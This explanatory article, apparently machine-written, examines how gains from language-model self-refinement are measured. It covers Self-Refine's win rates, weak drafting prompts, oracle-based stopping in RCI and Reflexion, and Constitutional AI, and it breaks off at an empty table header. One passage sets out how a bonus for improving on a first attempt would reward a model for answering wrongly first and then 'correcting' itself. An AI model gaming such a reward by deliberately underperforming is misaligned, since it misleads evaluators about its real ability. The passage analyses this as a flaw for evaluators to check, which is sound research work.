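# Measurement pitfalls in evaluating language model self-refinement

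## How self-refinement works and how its gains are scored

Self-refinement is a technique for improving a large language model's output without further training. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the draft based on that feedback. The cycle can run several times. Researchers mostly call it self-correction when the aim is to fix errors. It is easy to set up because it needs only one model and a few prompts. It also resembles how people revise their own writing, which probably explains some of its appeal.

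Published gains from self-refinement run to tens of percentage points on open-ended writing but are close to zero on mathematics. Some of that gap may be real, since a dull sentence is easier to spot than a wrong step in a calculation. But some of it comes from how researchers set up the comparison and what they counted.

### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Self-Refine*, which is also the source of most of the figures people still quote. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, so their results matter much more as the source of claims about self-refinement than as a description of current systems.

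The procedure uses one model, M, and three prompts. For an input x, it runs as follows:

- Draft: y₀ = M(draft prompt, x)
- Feedback: fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
- Rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(rewrite prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The rewrite step receives all the drafts and feedback so far, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes it has already criticised. This history grows with each round. After each piece of feedback, the program ends the loop if the feedback lists nothing left to fix or the output meets a task-specific criterion. It stops after four rounds in any case. Four full rounds take nine calls to the model, compared with one for a plain first draft.

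*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the field, reprints the prompts for one of the tasks, dialogue, which give a fair idea of what the feedback looks like. The feedback prompt contains worked examples in which a reply earns up to three points on each of ten traits, such as relevance, interest and fluency. In one example, a user wants to talk about Taylor Swift, and the reply only agrees that she is a good topic. It scores 17 out of 30. It gets full marks for fluency and safety but the lowest mark for being informative, interesting or engaging, which gives the model specific weaknesses to fix in the rewrite.

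### Seven tasks and their scores

Madaan and colleagues ran the loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4 they report these results, in per cent:

| Task | What the model has to do | What the figure counts | First draft | Refined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Continue a conversation | Share of head-to-head choices won | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| Sentiment reversal | Rewrite a review to flip its sentiment | Share of head-to-head choices won | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
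| Acronym generation | Find a good acronym for a title | Share of head-to-head choices won | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 |
| Code readability | Make a program easier to read | Share of variables with fitting names | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Constrained generation | Write text that includes a list of given words | Coverage of the required words | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Code optimisation | Make a program run faster | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
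| Mathematics | Solve school word problems | Share of problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 |

The paper's headline claim is an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The mean difference is 18.7 points across all seven tasks and all three models, and 25.0 for GPT-4 alone. The introduction gives a range of 5 to 40 points, but GPT-4's smallest and largest differences, 0.2 and 49.2, fall outside it.

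Madaan and colleagues used three kinds of metric. For tasks where earlier work offered an automatic measure, such as mathematics, code optimisation and constrained generation, they used that measure. For the other tasks, they had people compare a first draft with a refined version, without knowing which was which, and pick the better one. Because human comparison is slow, they also had GPT-4 make the same choice as a model judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. The head-to-head figures in the table are GPT-4's choices. They report that these choices agreed with the human ones 82% of the time for sentiment reversal, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. For code readability, GPT-4 instead estimated what fraction of a program's variables had sensible names.

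According to the paper, self-refinement barely improved results on mathematics because the feedback rarely identified errors to fix. A chain of reasoning can look consistent and still be wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. GPT-4 also had little room to improve, since it could have gained at most 7.1 points.

### How to read a win rate

The dialogue result, 25.4 for first drafts and 74.6 with refinement, looks like the largest gain of the seven. Both figures come from the same set of comparisons. GPT-4 looked at pairs, each with one first draft and one refined reply, and preferred the refined reply in 74.6% of them and the first draft in the other 25.4%. The 25.4 is therefore not a score that the first drafts earned on their own.

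Evaluators usually report such comparisons as a win rate, the share that one version wins. With no ties, a win rate of 50% means that the judge has no overall preference. The win rate for refined dialogue, 74.6%, is therefore 24.6 points above 50%, which is half the "gain" of 49.2.

The doubling holds in general. Let W, L and T be the percentages of wins, losses and ties, so that W + L + T = 100. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is W + T/2, and its distance from 50 is (W − L)/2. The difference column in the table gives W − L, which is twice that distance. For sentiment reversal, wins and losses add up to 40%, so the judge presumably preferred neither version in the remaining 60% of pairs. Counting half of those ties as wins gives a win rate of 66.2%, or 16.2 points above 50%. The same calculation gives 62.8% for acronyms.

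GPT-4 did choose the refined replies about three times as often as the originals. But averaging 49.2 with 0.2 is a problem because the first number is the margin by which refined replies were preferred over the originals, while the second is a change in the percentage of problems solved (roughly three more problems in a test of 1,319). If the three head-to-head results are expressed as points above parity and the other four are left unchanged, GPT-4's average falls from 25.0 to 17.3 with no change in any output. The second average is no more meaningful than the first, but the drop shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of unit.

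Win rates and accuracy also differ in a way that no rescaling can remove. A win rate measures which reply the judge prefers and how consistently, but not by how much. If refinement made every reply slightly better, and the judge could always tell, the win rate would be 100%. If it made half the replies far better and the other half slightly worse, the win rate would be 50%. Accuracy on mathematics has other limitations, but a solved problem counts the same before and after refinement.

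The human comparisons in the paper's appendix also give some sense of how much the choice of judge matters. The authors compared outputs blind on 150 examples per task. For dialogue, they preferred the refined reply 47.6% of the time and the first draft 19.7% of the time, and called the rest even. With ties split equally, that puts the refined replies 14 points above parity, compared with 24.6 points when GPT-4 was the judge. The samples differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but both favor the refined replies, and the human margin is much smaller.

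### One task, two scores

Sentiment reversal is the clearest case of a result that depends on how it is scored. Averaged over the three models, the head-to-head shares are 8.0 for first drafts and 36.6 for refined reviews, a difference of 28.6 points. Madaan and colleagues also report scores for each round, averaged over the same models. These rise from 33.9 for the first draft to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8 for the next three versions, a total gain of 2.9 points.

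For the two other tasks tracked round by round, the first and last scores match the averages in the main results. Code optimisation rises from 22.0 to 28.8 and constrained generation from 29.0 to 49.7. The figures disagree only for the task scored by preference, where the first draft has a score of 8.0 in one place and 33.9 in the other. A first draft can't have won both 8.0% and 33.9% of its comparisons with the refined version. Perhaps each round's output was compared with the same alternative text, but that is a guess.

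According to the appendix, the judge in the head-to-head comparison had to decide which of two reviews fitted the target sentiment better and also which had the more exciting language, so a review full of extreme phrases had an advantage over a plain one. Madaan and colleagues also ran an ordinary sentiment classifier, a small program that labels text as positive or negative. When the target was positive, GPT-3.5's direct outputs and the refined outputs both hit it 100% of the time. When the target was negative, the direct outputs hit it 92% of the time and the refined ones 93.6%. Refinement therefore had almost no room to improve how often the sentiment was reversed, and the gain the judge recorded was in vividness. Users may well want more vivid reviews, but the task's name implies that the gain was in reversing the sentiment.

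### Where the feedback comes from

In the loop Madaan and colleagues describe, all the feedback comes from the model that wrote the draft. This is usually called intrinsic self-correction, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, defines as revising an answer "without receiving new external evidence". External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as an error message from running a program, a page from a search engine or a comment from a person. A special case is an oracle, which supplies information that a real user would not have, most obviously the correct answer.

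The two kinds of feedback give very different results. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, tested both on the same models over several rounds. When the models had to find their own faults, most of them ended between 0 and 2.5 points below where they began, and proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained at most 2.6. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 31.3%. With explicit guidance about what to fix, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third round, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 98.2% by the fifth. Those last figures don't represent gains that a user could expect, because the guidance draws on the same checklists that determine the score, which makes it close to an oracle. Still, the contrast indicates that these models mostly could not find what was wrong, though they could correct it once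 they were told.

Kamoi and colleagues had reached the same view from the literature up to May 2024. They call feedback the bottleneck, and they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They allow exceptions for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. In constrained generation, for example, it is easy to check whether the required words appear in a text, which makes the 30-point gain there less surprising. Similarly, a model that has listed ten politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

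Later results vary by method, so a poor result for one loop does not show how other forms of unaided revision would perform. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, Self-Refine scored below the plain baseline for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. Chain-of-Verification, which has the model check its draft by answering separate questions about it, improved most results on the same benchmark. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the continuing failures to hallucination, unreliable checking and badly matched prompts, and describes efforts to train models specifically for revision.

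An average gain can hide correct answers that revision made wrong. Zhang tracked individual answers through revision in 29 open-weight models and counted how many went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, the same set of school mathematics problems that Madaan and colleagues used, but 19.1% of its initially correct answers became wrong. To gain that much despite those losses, the model can have had at most about 63% right at the start, even if revision corrected every error. GPT-4 started at 92.9%. A large gain can therefore reflect weak first answers as much as effective revision, so one would want to know whether those first answers were the best the model could give.

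### Three different questions

That last point is the centre of the survey by Kamoi and colleagues. Much of the disagreement in the field, on their account, comes from papers that ask simply whether models can correct themselves, when the phrase covers several questions that need different experiments. They separate three:

| Question | First draft | What the revision may use | Comparison that answers it |
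|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve its best possible first draft unaided? | The best the model can write | The same model and the same information | Revised answer against first draft |
| Can it do so with outside information? | The best the model can write, with that information wherever it would help | Tools, search results or extra training | Revised answer against first draft |
| Is the final output better than other methods give? | Any | Anything available in real use | Revised answer against strong alternatives at comparable cost |

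A "best possible" draft here is one written with full effort, using whatever the revision step can use. Suppose a system consults a search engine only when it revises. The revised answers will probably beat the drafts, but this would establish very little about revision, because the system could have searched before writing. Kamoi and colleagues call such a set-up unfair for the second question, though it remains a legitimate way to approach the third. Using a program that runs code and reports the errors only at the revision stage does not put the draft at a disadvantage, because there is no easy way to run code that does not exist yet.

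Oracle systems, which need the correct answer in order to work, are unsuitable for all three questions, because anyone who had that answer wouldn't need the system. A loop in which a different model does the correcting is unsuitable for the first two questions, which concern a model and its own drafts, but it can compete under the third.

The third question needs separate evidence because refinement uses extra computation that could be used in other ways. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classifies refinement as a sequential method, in which each version builds on the previous one. Parallel methods produce several answers independently, then combine them or select one. Self-consistency takes the most common final answer, and best-of-n takes the answer that a selector ranks highest. Parallel methods work if at least one answer is good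 and that answer is selected. An improvement over a single first draft does not show that refinement beats self-consistency or best-of-n.

A paper can switch from one question to another without making the change clear. Kamoi and colleagues discuss the example of RCI, a prompting method from 2023. Its evaluation compared revised answers only with first answers on arithmetic, but with rival methods on a set of computer tasks. Readers who take both results as evidence for "self-correction" are combining answers to different questions.

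Madaan and colleagues' results belong under the first question because they compare a model's revised output with its own first draft, without outside information. This comparison is the right one if the first drafts were the best the model could write, but Kamoi and colleagues object that the drafting prompts for several tasks were weak or even wrong. The third question can't be answered from this comparison alone, however large the gains are.

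Before crediting an improvement to refinement, then, one has to separate it from these sources of apparent gain:

- first drafts written from weaker instructions than the revisions;
- correct answers or scores that decide when the loop stops;
- rival methods that get less computation than the loop;
- judges that favour longer or more polished text whatever its content;
- judges that share a model or a context with the writer;
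- averages that add preference margins to changes in accuracy, or that conceal right answers turned wrong.

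## First drafts written from weaker instructions

Suppose one prompt asks a model to describe a hotel, and a second asks it to check whether the description mentions the price. If the draft omits the price, the rewrite will probably include it. The text has improved, and in a sense the model found the omission, but it looked for the price only because the second prompt mentioned it. If the first prompt had also mentioned the price, the model might well have included it in the draft.

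Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, identified weaker drafting instructions as a flaw in earlier evaluations. On their account, a well-trained model's first answer should already be about the best it can give to its prompt. Feedback acts as an additional prompt, and the rewrite responds to both. If the feedback prompt contains a requirement that the drafting prompt left out, the model has more information about the task when it rewrites than when it drafted. The rewrite can then be better even if the feedback misjudges the draft, because the feedback prompt still supplies the requirement.

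The measured gain is then the sum of two effects:

gain = effect of fuller instructions + effect of revising

When the refinement prompt includes requirements missing from the first prompt, comparing a draft with its rewrite can't show how much of the improvement came from the added instructions and how much from the model finding and fixing its own faults. Huang and colleagues argue that any requirement that is easy to state belongs in the first prompt, such as that a text should contain certain words, that code should be efficient or that a review should be positive. Madaan and colleagues reported gains on tasks corresponding to all three examples.

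### Constrained generation with a clearer first prompt

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on constrained generation, scored as before by coverage of the required words. Each list has 20 to 30 of these words, which the benchmark calls concepts.

The original drafting prompt consisted of ten worked examples, each with a list of concepts followed by a sentence, and then the new list. It had no explicit instruction to use every concept. A reader could work out that rule, since the sentences in the printed examples use every word on their lists. But those lists have only five words, and the examples also suggest that the answer should be one short sentence. The feedback prompt, by contrast, includes a direct question about which concepts are missing.

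For example, one printed draft for a list of 30 concepts is a single sentence about a toddler in a vest who removes plaster from a wall. It includes 16 of the concepts, which is a lot for one sentence, but leaves out the other 14, including the priest, the piano and the cupcake.

Huang and colleagues first repeated the experiment with the original prompts, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then replaced the drafting prompt with one that asked for "a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts" and kept the refinement prompts the same.

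| Drafting prompt | Draft, one call | Refined, seven calls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| Asks for all the concepts, rerun | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

In the rerun, the new, clearer drafting prompt raised coverage by 28.8 points, while refinement under the old prompt raised it by 8.1. A single call with the new prompt also achieved higher coverage than both seven-call results that started from the old one. The new prompt did not take much engineering, as Huang and colleagues describe it as "casually written".

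The published gain also shrank from 23.0 to 8.1 points with no change in the prompts. The most likely reason is a newer version of the model, though some of the difference could be noise, since Madaan and colleagues give margins of about nine points on each of the two published figures.

The 28.8-point improvement comes from the new prompt as a whole, not only from the word "all". The new prompt also asks for a paragraph, where the old one led into a sentence, and the printed version has no worked examples. With the same 30 concepts, the model wrote eleven sentences and missed only "rest". More space makes it easier to include every concept. The criticism of the original comparison is still fair, because the first prompt could also have allowed a paragraph.

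The drop from 81.8 to 75.1 is weaker evidence. If the rerun used the same 200 test lists as the original and coverage is treated as a simple proportion, the margin of error on the difference is roughly eight points, which is larger than the drop. The refinement prompts may also have contributed, since their examples repair short sentences and the model now had to revise a paragraph. One of those examples is also faulty. It lists "animal" as a required concept and criticises two sentences for omitting it, but then approves a third that also omits it, so a model that imitated this example would stop too early.

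Kamoi and colleagues require anyone who reports a negative result to use strong correction prompts, and this rerun doesn't clearly do so. So the experiment gives good evidence that most of the original gain came from a poor drafting prompt, but it doesn't establish that refinement does harm. It shows at most that this particular loop gave no measurable benefit once the first prompt was clear, even though there was still room to improve, with about 18% of the concepts missing from the better drafts.

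Huang and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4. In the published results, its first drafts covered 15.0% of the concepts, compared with 28.0% for GPT-3.5 and 44.0% for ChatGPT. It seems unlikely that the strongest of the three models was the worst at including words from a list. GPT-4 may have followed the short examples more closely than the others did, in which case much of its gain would come from the same weakness in the prompt.

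### The drafting prompts for other tasks

Kamoi and colleagues examined the prompts released by Madaan and colleagues. The most striking case is the prompt for first drafts of dialogue replies, which lists the traits a reply should have. Under "interesting", it describes the desired reply as "not interesting", and under "engaging", it specifies a reply that is "not very engaging and does not encourage further conversation". The feedback prompt then deducts points for dullness. The first-draft prompt also omits the eighth trait, safety, which the refinement prompts include.

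Kamoi and colleagues describe the first prompt as intentionally asking for flawed replies, but a copying error seems more likely. The description of an unengaging reply matches, word for word, a comment in the feedback prompt about a poor reply in one of the worked examples, so somebody may have pasted comments on a bad reply into a list of desired traits. Madaan and colleagues also say in their appendix that they told the model to write a reply that was good on all ten traits, which is presumably what they meant to do.

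The worked examples in the drafting prompt have a similar problem. In one, a user asks why kebabs are special, and the reply is "That's just the way it is." The same reply appears in the feedback prompt with a score of 17 out of 30. So it serves first as an example to imitate and later as one to criticise. The drafting prompt does include good answers as well, such as a lively reply about Taylor Swift.

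Whatever the cause, the error favours refinement on the same traits it seemed to improve. Madaan and colleagues inspected the outputs manually and found the refined replies "more engaging and interesting". They may well have been, but the model had been instructed to write first drafts with the opposite traits. Neither Kamoi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues reran the task with a corrected prompt, so we can't tell from their work how much of the published gain would remain.

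In sentiment reversal, the worked examples for drafting don't match those for refinement. The task is to turn a positive review into a very negative one, or the reverse. But the drafting examples that Kamoi and colleagues reprint move a review by only one step, from "very positive" to "positive" or from "positive" to "neutral", with explanations of how to tone the language down. All the positive-to-negative refinement examples end in a very negative review. They include instructions to add words such as "terrible" and "rot", and to make the result "extremely vile and negative".

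Only the later prompts asked for extreme language, which helps to explain why the gain on this task was mostly in vividness. Madaan and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4 had to reverse a short rave about some food. Its first draft called the food "atrocious". The feedback described this as already very negative and identified no fault in it, but still included an instruction to make it even more negative. The next version called the food abysmal and a nightmare, and the one after that called it revolting. The feedback was only passing on the instruction to escalate, which also appears in the worked examples for the rewrite.

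Two other tasks show the same imbalance, although Kamoi and colleagues don't discuss them in detail. For acronyms, the drafting prompt is a list of titles and their acronyms, with no stated criteria. The feedback prompt scores each acronym on five criteria: ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title, pleasant associations and how well known it is. When GPT-4 judged the results, its instructions listed the first four. The model therefore had most of the marking scheme when it rewrote an acronym, but only examples to infer it from when it wrote the first draft. Those examples did provide some guidance, since they include catchy acronyms such as SCUBA.

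The code readability task had no drafting prompt. According to the appendix, the loop starts with the model criticising programs taken from a collection of competition entries. Nobody had asked for these "first drafts" to be readable, so almost any request to tidy them up should help. A fairer starting point would be the model's answer to one plain request for a more readable version.

In code optimisation, by contrast, the drafting prompt makes the goal clear by pairing slow programs with optimised ones in its examples. The mathematics prompt shows problems with their solutions. GPT-4 gains least on these two tasks, as one would expect if weak drafting prompts inflated the other gains, but seven tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in difficulty and scoring. Kamoi and colleagues also list mathematics and coding among the tasks with weak first prompts, though the two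 examples they print are for dialogue and sentiment.

Some of this unevenness probably arose from ordinary prompting practice. Madaan and colleagues reused prompts from earlier work where they could, and they used worked examples even with models that follow instructions well, to treat all the models the same. A list of examples was a normal way to prompt models at the time. But each new feedback prompt had to include an explicit explanation of what makes an answer good, and that explanation was not added to the drafting prompt.

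### Does specific criticism add anything?

Madaan and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the feedback matters. They compared their usual feedback, which points to particular faults, with generic feedback and with no feedback. Generic feedback is a useful comparison because it restates the goal without identifying a fault. On code optimisation, for example, it might be "Improve the efficiency of the code".

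ChatGPT's first drafts made 23.9% of programs faster. Rewriting without feedback raised this to 24.8%, generic feedback to 26.0% and specific feedback to 27.5%. So a little over half of the 3.6-point gain came without any diagnosis of what was wrong with the program. All these differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are more than three points for both the 23.9% and 27.5% figures.

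On the acronym task, the preference score was 56.4 with specific feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback, and 48.0 with no feedback. Generic feedback therefore provided most of the benefit, though the difference between specific and generic feedback could easily be noise.

The sentiment reversal results support specific feedback more strongly. The preference score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and zero with none. But specific feedback on this task also supplies extreme words to add, so it contains new instructions as well as a diagnosis. Madaan and colleagues are right that better feedback gave better rewrites, but their comparison never changes the first prompt, so it doesn't show how much of that benefit a better first prompt would have delivered.

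### Constitutional AI and the use of revisions as training data

A weak first prompt is not always a mistake. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a model to be less harmful without people labelling harmful answers. The method begins with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The researchers gave this model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

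The model then criticised its own answer according to a written principle and revised it. It did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, each time using a principle picked at random from 16. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers, so that it would give the improved kind of answer straight away.

Kamoi and colleagues count this procedure as a case of weak initial instructions because the model is not told to make its first answer harmless. They point out that the initial prompt could simply include that instruction. The comparison is clearly an unfair test of whether a model can improve its best possible answer.

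But Bai and colleagues mainly wanted to make a model's answers less harmful before a second stage of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. A harmful first answer is a reasonable starting point because the method is supposed to turn a harmful model into a safer one. Its success depends on whether the revisions make good training data.

A separate model trained on human preferences rated the revisions less harmful than the original answers, and harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision. Human raters found the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than either. The later reinforcement learning stage made it much less harmful.

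None of this shows whether revision improves an answer from a model that has already been told to avoid harm, or whether the revisions make better training data than first answers written under that instruction. Testing either claim would require a comparison with such answers. Bai and colleagues also found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was harder to see by reading them. This could mean that much of the gain comes when the model first learns of the requirement, but the same pattern would appear if the model were simply good at spotting obvious harm.

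"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tests whether the written critique is necessary by comparing revisions made after a critique with revisions made without one. For small models, the critiqued revisions scored as less harmful. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, although the graph's caption says the critiqued revisions always scored slightly better. The introduction's general claim that critiques improve harmlessness is therefore too strong for the large models.

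When the researchers read examples from their largest model, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the first drafts. This is probably because the revision request includes an explicit instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, toxic or illegal, which the model can follow without an accurate critique.

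Because of this result, a better answer after a critique is poor evidence that the critique was right. The experiment doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise its own faults, since it still has to recognise harmful content to remove it. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

### Extra tools or training for the revision

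A revision can have advantages besides a better prompt. In RARR (Gao et al., 2023), a language model answers a question without search results, and the system then uses web search to find and correct mistakes in the answer. Any improvement therefore combines the effects of revising and searching, much as improvement from a fuller feedback prompt combines the effects of revising and better instructions.

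RARR is thus a real example of the set-up that Kamoi and colleagues call unfair, in which a system uses search only for revision. They contrast RARR with CRITIC and FLARE, two other correction systems, which use search for both the first answer and the feedback on some question-answering tasks.

Searching after drafting can help because the specific claims in a draft can suggest searches that nobody would have thought of from the question alone. If a draft gives a date for a battle, for example, the system can look up that date. Kamoi and colleagues recognise this as a real advantage of revision. To measure it, one would let the model search before it drafts and then test whether a second search, based on the draft, still helps.

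Training can create the same imbalance. Kamoi and colleagues cite Welleck and colleagues (2023), who gave the correcting model stronger training than the model that wrote the first answers. The correction may then look good because the correcting model is better at the task in general. Other projects avoid this by training the same model to draft, criticise and rewrite. SelFee, for instance, trained its model for all three steps on answers, feedback and revisions from ChatGPT.

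The problem gets worse if training rewards improvement itself. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, with scores r₁ and r₂ that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its reward is the second score plus a bonus for improving on the first:

reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. A model earns 1 if both attempts are right and 1 + α if only the second is right. A model that can solve the problem on the first attempt therefore earns more by getting it wrong and then "correcting" it. Training would widen the gap between attempts without improving the final answers.

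Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use a bonus for improvement in SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to correct themselves. In the first of its two training stages, the model learns to make better second attempts and is penalised if its first attempts move too far from what the original model would have written. Evaluators of any such method should check first-attempt accuracy before and after training, as well as the gap between attempts.

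### Vague prompts in real use

The strongest defence of weak drafting prompts is that real users write them, often forgetting to mention the tone they want or the details they need. Madaan and colleagues open their paper with someone who writes "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, notices that it sounds rude and rewrites it politely. A user who asked a model for such an email might not think to ask for politeness, so a refinement loop that added it would be useful.

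That is a good argument for using a loop, but showing that the loop is useful requires comparing it with other ways to fill the gap. Someone has to write the feedback prompt, and in their experiments, Madaan and colleagues chose the criteria and wrote worked examples for each task. A developer who knows that emails should be polite can put that in a standing instruction that the model sees before it drafts, and the user can keep writing vague prompts. In the constrained-generation rerun, this approach scored 20.7 points higher than refinement from the original prompt and used one call instead of seven.

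It may sometimes be hard to say in advance what a good answer needs. People often can't say what is wrong with a paragraph until they have read it, and the same could be true of a model. The feedback prompt would then have to leave the criteria open, perhaps by asking only what would make the draft better. If the model noticed that an email was rude without being asked about tone, that would be much better evidence that it can find its own faults.

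Huang and colleagues used open prompts of this kind on reasoning tasks, telling the model to review its answer and report any serious problems. Accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions fell for every model they tested. But they allow that results could be different for style and safety, because a model can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than it can find an error in its own reasoning.

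## Using correct answers or scores to decide when to stop

The rule that ends the loop can give self-refinement an unfair advantage, even when the draft and the rewrite get the same instructions. A model that revises all its answers will fix some wrong ones and spoil some right ones. If the program compares each answer with the answer key and stops as soon as they match, the model never revises a right answer, so its score reflects the answers it fixed but not the ones it would have spoiled.

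### The loss that an oracle removes

Three numbers describe one round of revision:

- p, the share of first drafts that are right;
- r, the share of wrong answers that revision puts right;
- h, the share of right answers that revision spoils.

If the model revises every answer once without help, then

unaided accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

If the program stops whenever the answer is already right, h drops out:

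accuracy with the oracle = p + (1 − p)r

The oracle raises final accuracy by p·h. Suppose a model starts with 75% of its answers correct (p = 0.75), fixes 20% of its wrong answers (r = 0.20) and spoils 10% of its correct ones (h = 0.10). Without the oracle, it keeps 67.5 of its original 75 points and gains 5, for a final accuracy of 72.5%. With the oracle, it keeps all 75 and gains the same 5, for a final accuracy of 80%. The same model with the same prompts therefore appears to lose 2.5 points without the oracle and to gain 5 with it.

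More rounds widen the gap. If r and h stayed constant, four rounds would bring the oracle version to 89.8% and the unaided version to 68.7%. With further rounds, the oracle version would approach 100% and the unaided version would approach r/(r + h), or 66.7%, regardless of its starting accuracy. In practice r probably falls, because the model corrects the easiest errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any after that, though by the third round GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% and a Claude model 61%.

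Unaided revision raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r is greater than p·h, or

r/h > p/(1 − p)

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on the share of first drafts that are correct (p), the share of wrong answers it fixes (r) and the share of right answers it spoils (h). At p = 0.5, r only has to exceed h. At p = 0.75 it has to be more than three times h, and at p = 0.9 more than nine times. Revision becomes harder to justify as first drafts improve, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In the same paper, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to find on a second look than a badly set-up problem. That explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on so few models.

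*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) directly measures h with and without an oracle, using GPT-3.5 on a difficult set of mathematics problems. With the oracle, both methods it compares necessarily changed 0.00% of right answers to wrong ones. Without it, one method changed 4.48% and the other 13.95%.

### RCI and Reflexion

Two well-known papers from 2023 used correct answers to decide when to stop. One of them, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023), introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), in which the model answers a question, is prompted to find problems with its answer, and then improves it. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the program ran this loop at most twice and stopped once the answer matched the correct label.

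Kim and colleagues are open about this. They explain that without labels the model tends to criticise answers that are right, and they print the unaided results in an appendix. All the figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in per cent:

| Benchmark | First answer | RCI with labels | RCI without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| MultiArith | 94.5 | 97.6 | 86.6 |
| AddSub | 88.6 | 89.8 | 83.1 |
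| SVAMP | 80.7 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| SingleEq | 86.6 | 94.5 | 83.1 |
| AQuA | 60.2 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6 | 68.1 | 46.1 |
| StrategyQA | 48.8 | 61.8 | 48.8 |

With labels, RCI beat the first answer on all eight benchmarks, but without them it scored lower on seven and about the same on the eighth. The paper says that unaided RCI matches the first answer on half of the benchmarks, although only three of the eight results are within two points. The labels also affect the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. On GSM8K, RCI with labels beat a single chain-of-thought answer by about three points, but the chain-of-thought run had no labels. Without labels, RCI scored more than nine points below chain-of-thought.

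*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used labels less visibly. A model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the evaluator checked whether each answer exactly matched the correct one. The model retried only the questions it had failed, and stopped retrying a question after three failures in a row.

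With the relevant passages in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. Shinn and colleagues describe such improvements as coming without access to the correct answer. That is true in the sense that the model's input never includes the correct answer, but it does include feedback after every attempt on whether the model's answer matched.

The experiment does contain one useful control. The baseline agents could also retry failed questions, but they solved none of them. Showing the agent its previous attempt helped, and adding a written reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points. Written reflections therefore probably help once an agent knows that it has failed. The experiment can't show how the agent would do if it had to judge for itself whether it had failed.

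*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reran RCI and Reflexion on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over models, RCI's effect ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 5.9. Reflexion without external tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six benchmarks and gained less than one point on the sixth. With external tools, it gained on all six.

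In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues' main mathematics results used no labels and showed gains of 0.2 points or less. They reported a separate test in an appendix, which *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) cites as showing a gain of about 5% when an external source indicates that an answer is wrong.

### The same loop with and without the answers

Huang and colleagues tested how much of these gains depended on the labels by running the loop with and without them. In the oracle condition, the program stopped at a correct answer, while in the unaided condition the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA without any documents, allowing up to two revisions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319, 1,221 and 100 questions, respectively. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random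 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the oracle | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
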